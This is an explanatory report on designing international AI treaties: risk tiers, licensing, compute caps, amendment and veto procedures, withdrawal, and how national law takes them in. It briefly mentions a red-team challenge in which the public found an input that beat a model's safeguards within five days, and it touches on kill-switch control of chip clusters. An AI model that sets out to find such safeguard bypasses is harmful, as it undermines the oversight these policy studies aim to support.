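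The paper offers these only as examples and accepts that some may fit better in separate treaties.

The wide scope could help with bargaining, because governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, notes that developed and developing countries perceive the risks very differently. A convention that covers both safety and benefits gives each group a reason to join. CIGI also argues that promises to share the gains from AI are easier to obtain before anyone has made those gains.

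The paper proposes negotiating the safety protocol early because AI could cause catastrophic harm within a few years. Developing countries might then hold back until the text on benefits is ready, as they did with the pandemic agreement. CIGI responds that governments can negotiate several protocols at once.

### Four tiers of risk

The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to public safety worldwide.

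| Tier | Risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions, though each government can set its own |
| Two | Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist |

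Reserving tier three for one laboratory is meant to stop companies and countries from cutting corners on safety as they race each other.

Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate which systems exceed it. The paper compares this to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. If scientists disagreed about a system, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate, which would give developers a reason to improve the measurements.

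A tier defined by risk avoids relying on compute thresholds, which can become outdated very quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Meta passed the second threshold with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

Risk tiers are difficult to apply because nobody can yet measure the risk reliably. Scholefield and her co-authors cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a novice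 make a weapon.

### The protocol's five bodies and its core group

CIGI proposes five bodies, which states could create or adapt from existing ones:

- A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the tiers and how to respond to violations.
- A scientific commission would assess the risk of different kinds of system and keep its assessments up to date.
- An agency would write the licensing standards, approve the national bodies that apply them, and monitor whether states comply. It would issue licences itself in countries without an approved body.
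- The joint laboratory would run the only facility allowed to train systems too risky for a licence.
- An adjudicator would settle disputes.

The council's tasks include "amendments to protocol", but the paper gives no voting rule for them and does not say whether a change would bind a state that disagreed. These questions mattered most in the ozone and shipping treaties. CIGI calls its recommendations preliminary and asks for more research on many of the details.

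The protocol could begin with a core group of states, which the paper does not name, and should eventually apply everywhere. Licensing could work reasonably well in a small group, since each member would control its own developers, but a ban would not, because a developer in a non-member country could still build the prohibited system. In the paper's scenario of rapid progress without reliable control methods, the licensing system would have to keep computing power away from anyone outside it who might build dangerous models. That would put heavy pressure on states that had never consented to the protocol, and it fits poorly with the paper's principle that a globally representative process should decide on risks everyone bears.

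### Breadth against depth

Villalobos and Maas wrote their chapter partly to add detail on treaty design to CIGI's proposal. They define a framework convention as a treaty that follows the two-step process, is usually open to many states, and requires each party to fulfil its duties whatever the others do. This last requirement would not suit a cap on training, which a government would want suspended if its rival withdrew.

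The chapter compares a broad convention with a series of separate, detailed treaties. Separate treaties might split the world into two groups. The United States and its allies could agree on light rules for model safety, while China could lead a group of excluded countries towards a treaty with strict safety duties and more sharing of benefits. A vaguely worded convention could include both groups. But states might ratify the convention and then refuse its protocols, so the same split could reappear over which protocols states join.

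A two-step process also gives governments time to learn. Villalobos and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to regulate when people know least about its effects. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades. The drawback of waiting is that the first duties are weak and vague, so ambitious governments can do more than is required but others will do the minimum.

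The chapter proposes a hybrid convention that would regulate in detail the matters on which states already agree and leave the rest to protocols. It would ban certain advanced systems, such as those that can plan far ahead, may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or are very easy to misuse. An international institution would begin checking compliance immediately. If states would not accept a full inspection system, the convention should at least contain a basic one that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. Members would also get economic benefits, such as access to each other's markets.

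The chapter's example of a hybrid is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left liability for accidents to a protocol. The parties adopted that protocol in December 1999, but it had not entered into force by the start of 2025. The Basel case therefore supports putting important duties in the convention itself, because duties left to a later protocol may never take effect.

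| Subject | CIGI | Villalobos and Maas |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and principles | Convention | Convention |
| Ban on the most dangerous systems | Safety protocol | Convention, where states agree |
| Checks on compliance | Mostly the safety protocol | Convention, at least in a basic form |
| Economic incentives to join | Left for further work | Convention |
| Future protocols | List of examples | List that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates |

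The two proposals might produce similar rules if states adopted CIGI's convention and safety protocol together, as hoped in the paper. They differ most for a reluctant government, which could join CIGI's convention and take part in its meetings while refusing the safety protocol, but could join the hybrid only by accepting the bans. The hybrid would probably have fewer members as a result.

How many members it lost would depend on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, which endorse "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Agreeing to those words is much easier than accepting a ban. For example, companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and governments would argue over whether a ban on far-sighted planning covered them. Fewer duties are probably ready for the first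 day than the chapter suggests.

### Licensing a large training run

Licensing shows how the two designs would work. Suppose a developer wants to start a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a country that has joined the treaty.

Under CIGI's convention alone, the developer would not need a licence. Once the safety protocol was in force in the developer's country, the commission would assess the risk of models of that kind. If it placed them in tier two, the developer would apply for a licence from its national authority, which might require outside safety tests and proof that the developer could protect the model from theft. Because the model would not exist yet, the tests would have to use earlier models or versions saved during training. The authority might therefore license the run in stages and stop it if a test went badly.

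If the commission later judged such models more dangerous, the models could move to tier three. The developer could then no longer train them, even with a licence, because only the joint laboratory would be allowed to. This would turn a licensing rule into a ban on private development. But states would have accepted the tiers when they ratified the protocol, which gives the change a stronger basis than a vote to create a wholly new duty. Even so, a government with large developers would probably demand a say in any move to tier three.

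Villalobos and Maas do not discuss where licensing should go, but their test suggests putting it in a protocol, because states do not agree on it. The United States has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The hybrid convention could require each party to control high-risk training on its territory, allow basic checks, and negotiate a licensing protocol within two years. A government with no controls would be in breach from the first day, though weak controls might be enough to comply. States would have to negotiate the protocol by the deadline but might not reach agreement.

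The drafters could also divide the licensing duty between the convention and a protocol. The convention would bar developers from starting a training run above a certain size without their government's permission, and a later protocol would set the standards for granting it. In the meantime, a lax government could approve every application, but it would at least know about each run. This seems the most promising use of the hybrid, because it requires little agreement on how to test models.

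### How long protocols take

The main objection to a framework convention is that governments may sign it, claim a success and never agree on protocols that require much of them. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a weak convention could create the illusion that the problem is under control and crowd out better solutions.

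The first five agreements in this table are the chapter's own examples.

| Convention | Later agreement | Adopted | Entered into force | Years since the convention's adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 4 |
| Climate change, May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 13 |
| Climate change, May 1992 | Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 24 |
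| Biological diversity, May 1992 | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | January 2000 | September 2003 | 11 |
| Biological diversity, May 1992 | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | October 2010 | October 2014 | 22 |
| Tobacco control, May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15 |
| Organised crime, November 2000 | Protocol on human trafficking | November 2000 | December 2003 | 3 |

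The chapter counts from the date each convention entered into force, which gives slightly shorter periods: 10 to 22 years for the climate and biodiversity agreements and a few months for the Montreal Protocol. By either measure, most of these delays would be far too long for AI. The table also makes framework conventions look more successful than they are, because it leaves out protocols that states never finished or never brought into force.

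Some of the delay came from starting late. Governments did not mandate negotiations on the Nagoya Protocol until 2004, twelve years after they adopted the biodiversity convention. Villalobos and Maas propose preventing this by listing the required protocols in the AI convention, perhaps with deadlines. The biodiversity convention is a partial test of this idea because it required its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms. They still took more than seven years to adopt one, which suggests that a list without firm deadlines does not help much.

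The trafficking protocol is more encouraging for CIGI, which names the organised crime convention as an example of the kind of treaty it proposes. Governments began negotiating that convention in January 1999, worked on three protocols alongside it, and adopted the convention and two of the protocols in November 2000. If states negotiated an AI convention and its safety protocol together, they would avoid a long gap between the two. But most governments already opposed human trafficking and had little to lose from the protocol. Licensing would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China, so negotiators could easily finish the AI convention long before its protocol.

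Defenders can also argue that the slow record is weak evidence against the framework format. Climate talks took a long time because governments disagreed about who should cut emissions and who should pay, and they might well have taken just as long to agree on a single detailed treaty. This is a fair reply, but it also means that a framework convention would not resolve such disagreements over AI.

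Economic incentives might be more effective. Villalobos and Maas cite a 2022 evidence review by Steven Hoffman and others, whose title states that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Trade and finance treaties were the main exceptions. The hybrid borrows from them by making market access depend on compliance, although this would probably influence the two leading states least.

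### The case against any binding AI treaty

The American government rejects any centralised international control of AI. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed it at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

Critics of binding rules can argue that they slow innovation. Licensing delays a project before its developer knows whether the model will be useful, and large companies can absorb the expense more easily than small ones. CIGI's tiers limit these burdens by exempting low-risk systems from licensing, but frontier developers would still face them, and would also lose their most advanced projects to the joint laboratory if the risks grew.

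It may also be too early to write detailed rules. If tests can't yet show that a model is safe, a licensing authority may approve dangerous systems and refuse harmless ones, and writing its testing methods into a treaty could make them hard to change. This is a good reason to keep test procedures out of the convention, but a weaker argument against a simple duty to obtain permission, because governments can improve the tests later.

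Other critics support international rules but think a treaty is unrealistic for now. Scholefield and colleagues describe work by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who would strengthen existing institutions and use non-binding agreements to prepare for binding ones. Robert Trager and his co-authors suggest an international organisation that certifies whether each state meets common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so states could face consequences for not meeting the standards even without a treaty.

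Voluntary agreements can also be slow. A column in The Indian Express notes that a UN expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, which are still not binding. The column recommends several layers of rules rather than a single treaty, with binding national law where frontier developers operate and international inspections only for the most capable systems.

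### New proposals and government responses

Later proposals differ on how much a single agreement should cover. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested one framework instrument with annexes that governments would negotiate. It would cover safety, access to AI and the compatibility of national rules, a scope nearly as wide as CIGI's. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) reports that the Strategic Foresight Group launched a narrower proposal, the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, in Geneva in July. The group would confine international limits to four extreme risks and review them as algorithms improve.

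Scholefield and colleagues would skip the framework stage. Their treaty would set a compute threshold for strict oversight from the start and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Others want outright bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) offers a draft agreement with fixed compute limits and a similar aim, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

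Some governments have moved closer to these ideas. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that they asked for mandatory testing and outside review, and for governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also wanted the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India.

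Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then called for a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly on 26 September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres later asked states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by 2027. Guterres did not say that the framework had to be a treaty.

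The 20 countries and the EU could be the core group CIGI describes. They could agree on common licensing standards and test them on their own developers, but they would still need the United States and China. China may be easier to bring in than its absence from the September statement suggests. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that it had already expressed support for a UN-led process to create an international AI institution. But China has less reason to accept licensing while the United States refuses.

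## A draft AI agreement that lets a technical body change training limits

One of the most detailed draft treaties on training limits would put the United States and China in charge, although neither joined September's call for control of frontier AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published the draft in November 2025. It would let one official lower the training limit in a day without first asking any government. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

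### The limits and the two bodies

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any permitted run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |

Even in 2025, the main limit was below the amount of compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure partly to leave a margin for better training methods. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so governments cannot stop people from using them. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

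The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The draft counts each calculation as a full operation, even at low numerical precision.

The Coalition Technical Body would monitor chips and training runs and decide which AI research to restrict. The Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the body's Director-General, who would serve four years and could have a second term. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

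Neither country alone could dismiss a Director-General, which gives the office some independence. But a Director-General who hoped for a second term would have a reason not to offend either country. If the two countries could not agree on an appointment, the post might stay empty, because the draft does not provide for an acting head.

### One cut in the limit, from day 1 to day 31

Article III lets the technical body propose changes to definitions and safeguards, subject to the veto. It is unclear whether an ordinary change takes effect if neither member vetoes it, or only once the Council approves it.

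The procedure for urgent changes is clearer. The Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk".

Suppose the technical body tests a new model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, within the limit of 10²⁴, and finds that it can do much of an AI researcher's work. The Director-General then lowers the limit to 3 × 10²³. Every party must prohibit larger runs, although a government may be unable to enforce an overnight change under its own law, and the change would face constitutional objections in the United States. The draft has no special rule for runs that have already passed the new limit, but the technical body could use a separate power to pause them if monitoring had revealed worrying capabilities.

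Between days 2 and 30, the American and Chinese governments study the evidence. Either might try to veto the cut immediately. The general veto has no waiting period, but Article III also provides that urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days", so lawyers could disagree about whether a veto can end the cut sooner. The drafters should settle this, because a veto on day 2 would leave the emergency power almost useless.

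On day 31 the lower limit continues only if both governments have approved it. If either has refused or not decided, the limit returns to 10²⁴. Under tacit acceptance, a government's silence would instead confirm the change. A cut that nobody opposed could therefore lapse because one government was busy with an election or a war. The Director-General could perhaps make the same cut again that day, since nothing in Article III forbids it, but a series of thirty-day cuts would defeat the purpose of the veto.

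Even with these gaps, the procedure is far quicker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's technical changes, which take about a year when nobody objects.

### What a veto would stop

If China vetoed the cut, the limit would go back to 10²⁴. American inspectors could still refuse every new run between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴, including runs in China, because each run needs written approval from both countries. Chinese inspectors could do the same if the United States vetoed a cut, so either country could impose the lower limit on new runs by itself.

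This makes the draft stricter than its voting rule suggests, but also easier to abuse. The draft does not list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse approval, so a government could delay a rival's commercial model and call it a safety decision. The rival would probably retaliate. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but either Council member can veto an exemption too.

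A veto has more effect below 10²² FLOP, where developers need no approval. If the technical body wanted to start monitoring at 10²¹ FLOP, one veto would leave training runs between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP unsupervised.

The veto also stops either country from raising the limit alone. An American government that wanted faster economic growth, for example, would need China's agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the veto protects only the limit on the number of operations, and developers can do more with the same number each year.

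### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run at a fixed limit can achieve what would have required *g*^*t* times as much computation at the start. The table gives that multiple for four values of *g*. The last two columns show it after roughly the time an ozone or shipping rule takes to become binding and the time states took to bring recent weapons protocols into force.

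| Annual factor *g* | 30 days | Six months | 16 months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 27 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 11 | 216 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 235 | 216,000 |

Most recent estimates of *g* are between 2 and 6. The MIRI draft uses 3, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which explains that a model needing 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6 but uses 3 in its own calculation, and warns of considerable uncertainty.

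These figures are hard to estimate precisely because researchers have to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using results from 38 benchmarks. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The figure of 60 comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which reports published estimates from 3 to 60. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so the paper is not independent support for it. A factor of 60 a year could hardly last long, since after three years developers would need only 1/216,000 of the original computation.

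A single value of *g* may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, which replaced an older type of neural network, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both innovations bring larger gains at larger scales. If much of the measured progress depends on developers training ever larger models, a cap might slow that progress too, and the limit would erode more slowly than the table suggests.

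Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at *g* = 3. AI systems that automate research could raise *g*.

Steady erosion is a weak argument for letting an official act within a day, because thirty days of delay increase what the limit allows by only 10 to 20 percent if *g* is between 3 and 6. A Council that took six months would usually be fast enough, provided the limit started well below the dangerous level. If it started at a tenth of that level, what it allows would reach the dangerous level in a little over two years at *g* = 3 and in about 15 months at *g* = 6. A 16-month procedure would take up more than half of that time in the first case and all of it in the second.

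The emergency power is more useful when something unexpected happens. Another innovation like the transformer would use up most of a tenfold margin at once. Tests might also show that models were dangerous at a level the parties had thought safe.

The calculation also weakens the claim that the veto prevents loosening. If one government vetoed every cut for three years and *g* stayed at 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The other government's inspectors could refuse the larger runs, but not runs below 10²² FLOP.

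The draft tries to prevent this by slowing progress. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips. If it reduced *g* from 3 to 1.2, what the limit allowed would grow by a factor of only 1.7 over three years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so they think governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Restrictions on research would still be much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, and they would cover work that many scientists regard as ordinary computer science.

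A schedule of automatic cuts, like those in the ozone treaties, would stop any one government from using its veto to weaken the agreement. But if the limit fell by two-thirds a year to match *g* = 3, it would reach 10²² in a little over four years. At that point, a developer with 16 unmonitored H100s could match today's 10²⁴ run in about a week, so the parties would also have to keep lowering the maximum size of cluster allowed without monitoring.

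Barnett concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if progress continued unchecked, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If a veto delayed a cut to the training limits, the later cut could not undo what developers had learned in the meantime.

### Amendments without a vote by the other parties

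Article XIV covers larger changes, such as adding a new duty or reorganising the Council. The Council sends a proposed amendment to all the parties with its reasons and the expected effects, and the amendment takes effect when the Council's members agree. It does not require acceptance by other governments, and they cannot opt out.

Suppose Japan has joined, and the United States and China decide to limit inference as well as training. Japan would receive the proposal and could send comments, and the Council might invite it to a debate, but it would have no vote. The draft sets no minimum period between sending out a proposal and adopting it. The Council must invite all the parties to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot overturn an amendment.

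Treaty law seems to permit this, because Japan would have accepted Article XIV when it joined. States have already accepted a similar arrangement in the United Nations, whose members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council has 15 members and can act with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes the decision.

The Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter alone, because two-thirds of UN members must also ratify any amendment. Like the Charter, the MIRI draft gives the great powers a veto, but it does not require wide support among members.

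Article XIV still limits the Council to revisions needed to achieve the agreement's purposes, so Japan could fairly object if the two governments used an amendment to favour their own chip companies. But disputes go to the Executive Council, so the same two governments would judge the complaint.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that an agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to approve. They also argue that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, which will have an outsized say under any rules. In their commentary, they say that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the only support Article XIV requires is the agreement of the Council's own members.

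The drafters could fix this without slowing urgent cuts to the training limits. They could let a third of the parties block an amendment by objecting within six months, while the Director-General kept the power to change the numerical limits immediately. Alternatively, an amendment that created a new duty could bind only the states that ratified it.

### Why other states might still join

Some governments might accept the arrangement because they fear superintelligence and have little influence over it. They would value a binding cap on American and Chinese developers more than a vote in a conference that could not control either country. Scher and colleagues expect more governments to take this view as they learn about the risks.

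The draft would also let parties keep running existing AI models on monitored chips, while states that don't join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

States that refused could face sanctions and, as a last resort, attack. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. If a government joined because others had threatened it with force, it might later argue that its consent was invalid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state was made to conclude it by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. Economic pressure does not normally make a treaty void.

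A few countries have enough leverage over chip production that they could demand more than access to chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The draft anticipates that such states may join the Council. Adding them would make the Council more representative, but each would have a veto, so decisions would be slower and easier to block.

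Taiwan would be in an especially weak position. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but the draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It would then have no right even to recommend amendments, and China would be one of the two governments adopting them.

### When the parties could raise the limits

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions could end once researchers had solved alignment problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI. These conditions appear only in their commentary, not in the draft's articles, so meeting them would not oblige either Council member to approve a higher limit.

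Under Finke's plan, the agreement would last only five years, the time the new organisation has to propose its conditions. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

If the parties deadlock, the limit in the MIRI draft stays until both leading states agree to raise it, whereas the agreement in Finke's plan would presumably expire unless the parties agreed to extend it. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could therefore refuse to extend Finke's agreement. Finke recognises that a fixed term also lets developers who expect the agreement to end spend its last years preparing for a race. However, an end date might persuade a government to sign if it would never accept a rival's permanent veto.

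It is hard to write a condition that is both accurate and easy to check. Finke rates progress in safety research and society's defences as the most accurate measure of risk, but only moderately easy to verify. Counting AI incidents is easier, but few incidents under the cap would not prove that larger models were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately.

Safety tests can give false confidence too. Finke describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None found an input that worked in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If the first result had been the treaty's condition for relaxing the cap, the parties would have relaxed it based on a defence that soon failed.

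Erosion of the limit complicates both plans. At *g* = 3, a fixed limit would allow 243 times as much effective computation after five years. By the time Finke's organisation had finished its work, better methods might have relaxed the limit more than the parties would have agreed to.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Both proposals let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording that several arms control treaties use. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, while Finke recommends four.

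Finke's shorter period is meant for a party that must respond to a new data centre in a country outside the agreement. In a study that Finke cites, only about 28 percent of 86 international agreements have a notice period shorter than this. If no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without such a clause normally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies that right.

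Scher and colleagues are more concerned with protecting the states that stay. During the twelve months, a departing state must work with inspectors to ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to an authority the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

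This would probably deter a small country from leaving, since it would lose its AI industry. The United States seems much less likely to give up most of the world's AI computing power in order to leave. The draft also doesn't suspend a departing Council member's vote, so the United States could refuse to approve any authority to take the chips. The other parties would then have to rely on sanctions or force against a nuclear power.

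Scher and colleagues accept that withdrawal is a weak point and cite North Korea, which left the non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either system would make withdrawal less useful, but both governments would have to trust that nobody could misuse or hack it.

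The draft's exit terms would be hardest on the countries that have no vote on amendments. Japan, for example, could not reject an amendment and could leave the agreement only by giving up its larger chip clusters.

### Giving the decision to safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give more power to technical experts and less to the two leading states. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They could also add other measures of risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, which developed the proposal, calls it a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" because a pause would depend on the institutes judging the risks unacceptable.

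Crossing the threshold would trigger audits instead of an automatic ban. The institutes would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. An outdated threshold would therefore do less damage than an outdated cap. If the threshold were too low, developers would face unnecessary tests but could still finish a safe model. But a dangerous model could escape testing if the threshold were too high.

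Experts could also revise a testing threshold more often than governments could renegotiate a ban. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties review a much lower limit, 10²¹ FLOP, at least once a year in Geneva. At *g* = 3, a threshold would erode by about 20 percent in two months and by a factor of three in a year.

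The weak point is the rule for when to pause training. Scholefield and colleagues want developers to convince the institutes that a model is acceptably safe, but they require a pause only when the institutes determine that it is not. Current tests will often leave the institutes unable to tell whether a model is acceptably safe. The treaty would need to specify whether training continues while they are unsure.

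The institutes could also disagree. They may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so Scholefield and colleagues expect them to accept each other's results. The American institute would then judge most of the leading American models, under a government that might not want to stop them. China had no official institute when the proposal was written, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The United States would have to decide which of the five it trusted to test Chinese models.

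## What national law allows governments to accept without a new ratification

A treaty may let a conference or an official lower a training limit within months, or even within a day, but developers follow national law, which does not always change when the treaty does. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a government cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Article 46 lets it argue that it had no constitutional power to accept the treaty only if the violation of national law was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A state can therefore owe other states a duty that its own courts will not enforce.

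In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, and fifty other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them that they could contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this judgment bound the country internationally. But it held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without a statute, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

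### How the United States accepts an obligation

The Constitution lets the President make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty.

Presidents also make agreements with the approval of Congress, which requires a majority in both houses. They often do this for trade, as with the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. This route would suit an AI cap because Congress would have to pass a law to enforce the cap anyway, and could approve the agreement in the same bill. The bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, fewer than the 67 a treaty needs when all senators vote.

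A US President can make some international agreements without Congress. In 1981 Jimmy Carter settled the hostage crisis with Iran by agreeing, among other things, to move many American claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the deal, partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements. No comparable practice supports a President who wants to forbid an American company to train a model. A later President could also usually abandon an agreement made this way.

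These routes govern how the United States joins an agreement. Whether a later decision by the parties also becomes American law is a separate question. The main case on that question concerns a pesticide.

### The methyl bromide case

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting, and the gas destroys ozone. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits so that developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

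The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and held a special meeting the following March, where they allowed 8,942 tonnes for sixteen kinds of use. American companies could produce 7,659 tonnes of this, and the rest had to come from stocks. In their decisions, the parties also told governments to take account of existing stocks and to allow new production only after users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need.

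In December 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should have subtracted existing stocks, which seemed to be at least as large as the country's allowance for the year. It also objected that the rule let other users draw on those stocks, and that the EPA had not checked whether a smaller total would be enough. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed amounts and that everything else in the decisions was only advice.

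In August 2006, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol. The EPA's rule was therefore valid even if it contradicted those decisions.

Randolph reasoned that the protocol did not specify the details of the exemption, so the later decisions filled a gap rather than interpreting its words. He called this an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce in contracts either. He also noted that the other governments had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States.

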